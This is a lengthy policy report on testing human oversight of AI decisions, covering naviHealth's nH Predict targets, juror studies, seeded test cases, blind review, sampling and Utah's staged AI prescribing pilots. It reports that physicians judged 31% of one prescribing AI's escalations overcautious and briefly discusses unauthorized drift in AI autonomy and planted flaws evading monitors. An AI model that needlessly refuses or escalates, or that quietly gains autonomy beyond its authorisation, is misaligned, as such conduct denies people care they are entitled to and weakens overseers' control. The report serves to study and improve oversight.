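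### Whose interests the reviewer serves

Accountability pushes a reviewer towards whatever the people she answers to want, and an employee usually answers to her employer. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a relevant experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

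The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias. The choice of system therefore affected fairness more than the presence of a human did. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's own summary, adds that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination, but the equal rates of following advice show only that oversight failed to stop it.

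In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The interviewees were volunteers, and what people say in a workshop may differ from what they do at work. Still, the behavior they described is unsurprising, because an employee who rejects the most profitable applicant on grounds of fairness has to explain that to a manager, but will probably never have to explain a wrongful rejection to the applicant.

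An employer that wants fair decisions has to make fairness one of the things reviewers answer for, and tell them what to give up for it. Otherwise they will make that trade-off themselves, usually in their employer's favour.

### The nH Predict case

The dispute over naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, involves the same conflict on a much larger scale. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of 6 million earlier patients. It estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing home.

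STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 the algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She had spent her life savings by the time a federal judge, more than a year later, called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

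UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients, collect their records and can approve care. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only staff who can deny coverage. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule these reviews, though the company says they set the dates by their own clinical judgment.

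On paper this arrangement is careful, because one person can approve but a refusal requires a doctor, much like the rule suggested earlier for refusals at the benefits office.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth set a goal for coordinators in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, it narrowed the goal to less than 1%. The company calculated this across all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, the 2023 goal was to keep their combined stays under 101 days.

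One coordinator told the reporters of having 27 patients, one of them with an estimate of 17 days. If all 27 had that estimate, the 1% target would allow

$$27 \times 17 \times 0.01 = 4.6 \text{ extra days}$$

for the whole group. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would use up more than that. The 2023 goal did count short stays, so patients who went home early would make room for others, as would patients who got worse and returned to hospital.

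Former coordinators said they could be disciplined for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was not the only reason.

A physician could still overrule coordinators who did ask for more days. In 2021 staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document.

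UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards employees for doing so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees by it alone. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, naviHealth calls the predictions "estimates only". In court, UnitedHealth argues that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant to whether an algorithm denied care, because coordinators can't deny care.

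That last argument is weak because the coordinator decides which cases reach a physician, and physicians can't cut off a stay that she extends herself. She still has formal authority to approve more days, but the target gives her a strong reason not to use it, since extensions count against her and denials don't. More cases then go to physicians, with records she assembled and at a time the algorithm helped set. Even if the physicians decided every case honestly, the target would still have influenced how many patients lost their coverage.

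It is still unclear how far this happened. The internal documents are good evidence that the target existed, and naviHealth disputed only the target's role. The evidence on its effects comes mostly from a few former employees, some anonymous. Walter's file shows a naviHealth medical director citing the 16.6-day estimate shortly before the denial, but that case involved another insurer and happened before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

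Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. That share can't show how many of all denials were wrong. The complaint's figure for the share of policyholders who appeal, about 0.2%, comes from a different insurance market. Its account of the 1% target relies on STAT's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation of the target.

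In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and the court will consider whether that was true.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) settled a dispute over evidence by requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board, but not nH Predict's source code or data. The magistrate judge found the coordinators' records directly relevant. She also cited a 2024 Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled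 after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Hiring naviHealth changed more than the software, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

At a hearing on September 1, 2026, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations about targets and discipline. This denial doesn't necessarily contradict what naviHealth told STAT, because the plaintiffs alleged that the company deliberately used targets to limit employees' discretion. As of that filing, the court had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients, or ruled on whether the algorithm replaced the physicians.

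Answering the contract question may also leave much of the problem unresolved. A court could find that a physician made every denial, as promised in the plan documents, and still not decide whether the targets were proper. Under the matching principle, physicians should answer for denials they signed without reading the file, and coordinators for the records they prepared. The executives who set the target at 3% and then 1% should answer for how those targets affected everyone else's judgment, because they controlled the target and had the data to see its effects, even though none of them had to sign a denial.

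### Three ways to name an owner

Since 2016, Britain's financial regulators have required banks to give each senior manager a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalize her personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A case without AI shows how an individual can be held responsible when a firm relies on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier adequately. He could have asked harder questions about whether the software was ready, even though he couldn't have fixed it himself.

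Regulators seem inclined to apply the same approach to AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May 2026 that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This makes sense for a bank that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, because nobody could check each one. It helps less when the bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, because making a named executive accountable doesn't get her application reviewed again. A bank can hold an executive accountable and also have a person review decisions, and it probably should do both for serious refusals.

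Professional sign-off makes a licensed person, such as a doctor or lawyer, responsible for the decision. Its main advantage is that the professional answers to a body outside the company, which gives her a reason to refuse an improper instruction and some protection when she does. Its weakness is that a company can pay professionals to sign without exercising judgment. Cigna's doctors and naviHealth's medical directors all had licences. The licensing body could in principle discipline someone who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, but it would first have to find out, and the company could replace her the next day. Sign-off works better when the professional controls her own caseload.

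The third option is to make the vendor answer for the decision. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It gives a result without a specialist reading the image, so family doctors can use it. Its maker has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This fits the matching principle well, because the vendor can test and improve the system, while the family doctor can't read the image and shouldn't have to answer for the reading.

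The arrangement depends on a narrow task with a right answer that someone can check later. The clinic still has to take a clear photograph, choose suitable patients and make sure those who test positive see a specialist. A general-purpose model that drafts refusal letters isn't limited to such a task, and its vendor will reasonably say that it can't know the benefits office's rules or the claimant's circumstances. The vendor could be liable for exceeding a promised error rate or failing to give notice of changes, but probably not for decisions on individual claims.

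The office should make its head accountable for all claims, because she sets the targets and can stop the office from using the AI. Claimants then need to know only her name. Reviewers should answer to their supervisors for how they handled the claims they opened, and the vendor should answer to the office under the contract.

### Liability and disagreement with the AI

Whatever an organization decides internally, its reviewers will also consider how a court would judge their decisions. For radiologists, disagreeing with AI looks risky. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but about 73% of jurors sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had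 rejected its finding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if there was no AI.

The difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection, while disagreeing clearly hurt the radiologist's case. Jurors seemed more lenient once they knew how often the AI raises false alarms.

In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected its advice gained no similar advantage.

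Both experiments used short written cases, and the participants didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear from expert witnesses. The experiments also measured what jurors think, so the effect on doctors is a prediction, though a plausible one. A radiologist who accepts a false alert sends a healthy woman for another test, which rarely leads to a lawsuit. If she rejects a correct alert, the software has a record of the warning she ignored. She will therefore be tempted to accept alerts she thinks are wrong.

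In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists rejected about half of the AI's alerts. If they had accepted every alert for fear of a lawsuit, they might have found more cancers, but their review would have lost most of its value.

The same fear may affect reviewers who don't expect to end up in court. A reviewer at the benefits office who overrides the AI and pays a fraudulent claim can be blamed personally, while one who agrees with a wrong refusal can say that she followed the system. The office can't change what jurors think, but it can judge an override by the evidence in the file at the time, promise to defend reviewers who recorded that evidence, and ask the same questions when a reviewer agreed with the AI and the AI was wrong.

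## Testing whether the human review works

The benefits office has to find out that a recommendation was wrong before it can ask a reviewer why she agreed with it. It also has to check its plans' assumption that reviewers with 36 minutes per claim catch 80% of the AI's errors, because nobody has measured this so far.

Auditors have a similar problem with financial controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve large payments. *AS 2201*, the standard for testing these controls from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, separates design from operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually carry it out that way. An auditor can usually judge the design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from start to finish, question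 staff and read the documents.

Testing whether the review operates as designed takes more evidence. The standard lists four kinds, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is not enough on its own. In the benefits office, an auditor could ask reviewers whether they open the payslips, watch them for a morning, read the case records, or have someone else decide the same claims from the files. Records are weaker evidence than they look because an approval can be on file without any sign of what the reviewer considered, as Mondaq points out.

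Cigna required a doctor to sign certain denials, and that rule might well have passed a review of its design. Doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which is evidence of how the rule worked in practice.

The standard also requires less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. An office can reasonably act on a few days of terrible results, but a few good days don't prove much.

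### The limits of override rates

Many organizations will start with the override rate because their software already records it. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to TechDispatch. That figure could mean that the system was very good or that the officers had stopped questioning it. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two when most outputs go through unchanged.

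A higher rate is no easier to interpret. Careful reviewers at the benefits office change about 27 of the 200 flagged claims each day, correcting 24 of the 30 errors and spoiling 3.4 correct recommendations. Suppose that other reviewers changed the same number of claims but picked them out of a hat. They would correct

$$30 \times \frac{27.4}{200} = 4.1$$

errors and spoil about 23 correct recommendations. The flagged claims would end up with about 49 wrong decisions, compared with 9 under the careful reviewers and 30 with no review at all. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two groups apart.

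A very low rate, like that of the Polish clerks, is more useful because it limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. But to turn that limit into a catch rate, the office has to know roughly how many errors there are.

### Ability and readiness to override

The catch rate and the wrong-override rate together show much more clearly how well the review works. *Signal detection theory*, a branch of psychology, uses such a pair of rates to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they act.

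In this theory, a reviewer has some level of suspicion about each claim, which tends to be higher when the AI is wrong. She overrides when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for detection in general. Her *criterion* is the threshold, or how much evidence she needs before she acts. With catch rate $q$ and wrong-override rate $f$,

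$$d' = z(q) - z(f), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\frac{z(q) + z(f)}{2},$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Hurried | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Random | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0 | 1.1 |

If hurried reviewers catch only 30% of errors, telling them to override the AI more often lowers their criterion but doesn't make them better at spotting errors. To catch 80% with a sensitivity of 1.5, they would also have to change about 25% of the correct recommendations. Across all 1,000 claims, they would correct 40 errors and introduce about 230 new ones. Hurried reviewers need more time or better evidence. Encouragement to override makes more sense for reviewers who can see the errors but are afraid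 to act on them.

These figures are a rough guide because they assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. The distinction is still useful when an office changes its screens or forms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a new design can change how much evidence people require without the change showing up in their accuracy or their agreement with the AI.

### Seeded cases

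A *seeded case* is a case with a known error, placed among real ones to test whether reviewers catch it. The benefits office could take old claims for which it has established the right answer, change the names and dates, and add ten a day to the flagged claims, five with a wrong recommendation and five with a correct one. The correct ones are needed because a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would otherwise get a perfect score.

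After 20 working days, reviewers would have seen 100 seeded errors. If they caught 80, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.078,$$

so the catch rate is 80%, give or take 8 points. That is precise enough to rule out 30%. Cutting the margin in half would take four times as many seeds. At 36 minutes each, the 200 seeded claims use 7,200 minutes, or one full day of the office's review time, plus the work of preparing them.

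Airports have the most experience with this method. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught one. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. Projected-image scores one standard deviation higher were associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

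But the projected images were easier to find than the smuggled items, of which screeners found 79%, so an airport shouldn't expect someone who scores 90% on projected images to find 90% of real bombs. This may be partly because some projected images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of images, and 24% contained visible artifacts. Scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues can't say whether the screeners improved or came to recognize the images. They recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

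The study also shows how hard it is to measure one person. An airport needed about 100 projected images per screener for the minimum reliability that psychologists recommend, and that is only adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a poor score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended reliability required more than 200 images on average. For the office's 20 reviewers, even 100 seeded errors each would take

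$$20 \times 100 \times 36 = 72{,}000 \text{ minutes},$$

or ten full days of everybody's time. The office can measure its reviewers as a group within a month, but it has no business ranking them on five seeds each.

Reviewers should not know which cases are tests. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

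By the formulas above, the radiologists' criterion fell from 0.2 in the clinic to −0.3 in the laboratory. About 1% of the clinic's images showed cancer, compared with half of the laboratory's, so the fall fits Evans and colleagues' explanation that people demand more evidence for things they rarely see. Sensitivity also rose from 1.4 to 1.8, but this may be chance because there were so few cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain everything. Either way, an announced test full of errors would probably have made these radiologists look better than they were at work. Five seeded errors a day would do little harm at the benefits office because they would raise the share of errors among flagged claims only from 15% to about 17%.

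Seeding, or adding test cases to reviewers' work, is better at measuring reviewers than at improving them. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added test images to simulated breast screening in two laboratory experiments. The test images shifted people's criterion for calling an image abnormal in the first experiment, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity over having two people read each image.

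A low score also doesn't show why the overseer missed the seeded errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between information that is missing, information that the overseer doesn't notice and information that she misinterprets. An office that finds out which of these happened will know whether to change the file, the screen or the training.

If the office places the seeds only among the flagged claims, it tests only the reviewers. Placing them among all 1,000 claims also tests whether the triggers send errors to a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies that build AI, based on the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and people.

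### A forensic laboratory's blind tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, runs a seeding programme that an office could copy more easily than an airport's. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center's quality staff submitted 973 test cases between 2015 and 2018, with invented suspects and real police packaging. They aimed for tests to make up 5% of each section's cases by 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of the test cases by the end of that year and had recognized 51 as tests.

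Small details gave away some of the test cases. The handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it.

All 901 results were satisfactory, but only in a narrow sense. In one drug case, the analyst and the supervisor both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, and their analysis made that examination impossible. The laboratory then added another check. Before testing reviewers, a benefits office should decide whether a reviewer passes if she reaches the right answer but ignores a letter that needed a reply.

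Blood samples for the toxicology section cost about 29,000 dollars in 2018, while supplies for all the other sections together cost only about 1,100 dollars. Labour matters more than materials, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. A benefits office wouldn't have to buy blood samples, but it would still need staff to write convincing payslips for its test cases.

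### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a real claim without knowing what the first reviewer or the AI concluded. This is the auditors' strongest kind of evidence, and using real claims avoids the problem of unrealistic seeds. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing describes it as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. This allows for reflection, but the first decision can influence the second.

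Houston's firearms examiners can normally see a colleague's notes when they check that colleague's work. The laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases, and in 8 of them the two examiners reached different conclusions about at least one item. They settled all eight by discussion. A 20% disagreement rate is high for work that judges and juries rely on, although with 40 cases the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and the examiners knew they were doing a blind check.

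At the benefits office, ten blind second reviews a day would take 360 minutes, or 5% of review time. They would show how often reviewers disagree, but a third person would have to decide who was right. They would also miss any error that both reviewers make, such as when neither can see that the claimant's January pay record is out of date.

In some decisions the right answer is unclear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical supplier of hiring software that defines fairness as meeting minimum selection rates for minority groups. It's debatable whether the employer's reviewers should have to adopt that standard, and without an agreed one nobody can count their errors. The benefits office has an income rule to test its reviewers against. Where the rule leaves room for judgment, the office could ask a small panel to set the answer before the test and drop claims on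 which the panel can't agree.

### Random samples of unreviewed claims

None of these tests covers real errors among the 800 claims a day that nobody reviews. To find them, the office has to draw claims at random and examine them properly. If it samples 800 and finds 20 errors, the rate is 2.5%, with a margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.025 \times 0.975}{800}} = 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.4% and 3.6%, which means 11 to 29 errors a day. Review of an average claim pays for itself above 3.4% on the office's earlier assumptions, so even this large sample doesn't quite settle whether leaving these claims unread is right. At ten claims a day, the sample would take 80 working days and 5% of review time.

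The people who check the sample also make mistakes, which matters a lot when errors are rare. If they catch 80% of the 20 errors and wrongly object to 2% of the 780 correct decisions, they will report 16 real errors and about 16 false ones. The office would conclude that its error rate is 4%, although the rate in the sample is 2.5%. It should have a second person confirm every error they report.

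The sample also shows how well the review process works as a whole. Each day, reviewers catch 24 of the 30 errors in the claims they open, or 80%. But the office has 50 errors a day, so the process catches only 48% of them. A manager who reports only the 80% figure leaves out the 20 errors in claims that no one opened.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random samples to test an AI model that flags possible fraud in requests for benefit advances, which are early payments to people who have claimed Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff decide both the requests the model marks as high risk and a random sample of requests. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The benefits office's triggers are equally good by this measure, since 15% of flagged claims contain errors,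 compared with 5% of all claims.

This comparison could mislead if staff looked harder at claims they knew the model had flagged. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, reports that caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. Hiding the score makes the comparison much more trustworthy. But the comparison still measures how well the model selects cases, and the department's figure doesn't show how many frauds the caseworkers missed.

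The European Data Protection Supervisor accepts sampling where offices can't review everything, but points out that sampling finds harm only after the decision has taken effect and doesn't directly help people outside the sample. Its briefing recommends covering different groups of people, sampling risky or low-confidence cases more heavily, and being open about the method. If an office samples doubtful claims at five times the normal rate, it must count each of them a fifth as much when it estimates the overall error rate.

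Checking a sample of decisions cannot replace human review where the law requires a person to be involved. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator treats ad hoc spot checks as insufficient, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

### Comparing decisions with later outcomes

Some errors come to light without the office looking for them, through appeals, corrections or debts that it has to recover. Using these errors to check the human review takes little extra work if the office already keeps a record of each decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record whether people found each defect during review, after review or only once the product was in use. The same kind of log would work for a benefits office.

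But the outcomes an organization sees are a biased sample. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 claims, with the same mix of cases. One approves 80, and 8 of those payments later prove wrong, a rate of 10%. The other approves only the safest 50, and 3 prove wrong, a rate of 6%. The stricter reviewer looks better, but 25 of the 30 extra claims she refused came from people who were entitled to the money, and her record won't show those mistakes unless they appeal.

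An office that rewards reviewers for approving few bad payments will get more refusals. It can reduce this distortion by reopening a random sample of refusals and assigning claims to reviewers at random. Random assignment allowed researchers to compare strict and lenient bail judges. Even then, some outcomes take months to appear, and by then the supplier may have replaced the AI model.

### Switching review on and off

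The most direct way to learn whether review helps is to withhold it from some cases. Over two days, the benefits office could randomly choose half of its 400 flagged claims for review and let the AI's recommendation stand on the rest. A panel that didn't know which claims had been reviewed would then decide all 400. On the office's assumptions, the panel would find 30 wrong decisions among the 200 unreviewed claims and 9 among the 200 reviewed ones, a difference of about 10 points, give or take 6. At 36 minutes per claim, the panel's work would take 14,400 minutes, or two full days of the office's review time.

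People in the unreviewed half would suffer from errors that a reviewer would have caught. The office can avoid this by holding the letters until the panel has finished, though this delays them. Alternatively, it can score the AI's original output and the reviewer's final decision on the same claims, so that every claim gets reviewed. This takes fewer resources and is probably good enough for most purposes, but it can't show how having a review changes other people's behavior. For example, intake clerks may take less care over a file if they expect someone to check it.

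Sweden's MASAI trial came close to removing part of the review in real use. Most images in its AI group were read by one person instead of two, and the rate of cancers missed by screening did not rise. The benefits office would find it more useful to vary review time, randomly giving reviewers either 7.2 or 36 minutes per claim and seeding 100 errors into each group. The office planned its whole review process around catch rates of 30% and 80%. A difference that large would be unmistakable in this test, so the office would find out if its guess was wrong.

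### Objections to seeding

Seeding involves real deception, but it can be limited to hiding which cases are tests. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them with projected images, and the radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent before it began. ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide from the UK regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The benefits office should tell reviewers that it seeds claims, why it does so, and that nobody will face discipline for missing one. It also has to make sure that a seeded claim can't trigger a payment or a letter to a real person.

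The complaint about wasted time has more force, because the ten seeds a day take the place of ten real reviews. Each careful review of a flagged claim prevents about 0.1 wrong decisions on balance, so unless the office pays for overtime, a 20-day test leads to roughly 20 more wrong decisions, which harm claimants. But if the true catch rate were 30% instead of 80%, reviewers would be missing 15 more errors a day than the office believed, and fixing the problem would prevent more wrong decisions within two days than the whole test caused.

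Reviewers may also try to spot the tests. Houston gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each test they correctly identified and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts had to explain what gave the test away, which helped the quality staff make better ones. Under the US audit standard, auditors should vary their tests from year to year for a similar reason. Airport tests carry a subtler risk, because screeners who only see threats in tests may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system indicates it wasn't a test.

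Managers gaming the test is probably the bigger danger. The US government paid bonuses to states that reported low error rates in food benefits, and the states measured those rates by rechecking samples of their own cases. Florida's welfare department agreed to pay $17.5 million to settle allegations that it had biased those checks starting in 2010, according to the US Department of Justice. A consultant who had advised several states settled similar allegations.

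In its guide, the ICO asks organizations to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. Setting these before the test makes it harder to change the target afterwards. Houston's quality staff are separate from the laboratory sections they test and report directly to top management. At the benefits office, the manager who sets caseloads and triggers would have an interest in a good result, so whoever plants the test cases and counts how many reviewers miss should report to the head of the office.

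## Widening or narrowing the AI's authority

Once the benefits office has test results, it can use them to decide whether to give its AI more or less freedom to act. Under *staged authority*, an organization makes such changes in steps tied to evidence. Before the AI starts, the organization decides what the AI may do at first, what evidence is required for the next step, who approves that step, and what would return the AI to an earlier one.

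The office could begin with one type of claim, such as housing support renewals that the AI would approve. At first a person decides each one. Later the AI's approvals take effect and a reviewer checks them within a week, and then the office checks only a sample. The office should hand over only as many claims as its reviewers could go back to deciding by hand, since 700 claims would take them three and a half days.

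### How authority drifts

An AI system can also gain authority without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose claims grow by 10% a month while the office keeps its 20 reviewers and still flags a fifth of all claims. Reviewers start with 36 minutes per flagged claim. That falls to 24 minutes at 1,500 claims a day and to 7.2 minutes at 5,000 claims a day, which the office reaches after about 17 months. The written rules haven't changed, but the office assumed that reviewers this hurried catch only 30% of errors.

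*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates authority, meaning what a system may decide, from autonomy, meaning how independently it decides in practice. Drift is a rise in autonomy that nobody authorized. The paper proposes scoring autonomy continuously and tests the score in a simulated beer supply chain. The score was only weakly linked to costs, so a rise is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself mean that results are getting worse.

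The benefits office could track the average time reviewers spend on each claim they review. If it fell below 30 minutes, which would happen at 1,200 claims a day, the head of the office would have to either hire more reviewers or sign a decision to accept shorter reviews.

### The Utah prescribing pilots

Utah has written staged authority for AI into public contracts. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the contract.

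Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out its stages. A summary from the office gives the terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's AI goes further and has issued new prescriptions for acne creams and gels since October 5, 2026. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes Nolla's stages, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports the patient numbers.

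| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients (two physicians each) |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
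| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

A hard stop is a rule that makes the AI block a patient or hand her over to a clinician, for example because she is pregnant. Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in its first 250 requests. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a passing score.

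In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

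TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious. If the AI had acted alone, then, it would have renewed about

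$$1{,}000 \times 0.72 \times 0.09 = 65$$

prescriptions in every 1,000 requests where a physician wanted to know more first.

The 91% agreement rate may be less worrying than it sounds. In an update about three months into the pilot, published in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the highest score any system could honestly get on this task, and a pass mark of 98% would mainly reward reviewers for going along with the AI. Legion's narrower list of drugs may leave less room for disagreement.

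There is little evidence either way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review, but said in its update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

Utah has since tightened the agreement. Doctronic's AI could originally advance to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the nearly 200 drugs on its list. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state must still approve the move to the second stage, which matters because reaching 250 shows only how many prescriptions the system has handled.

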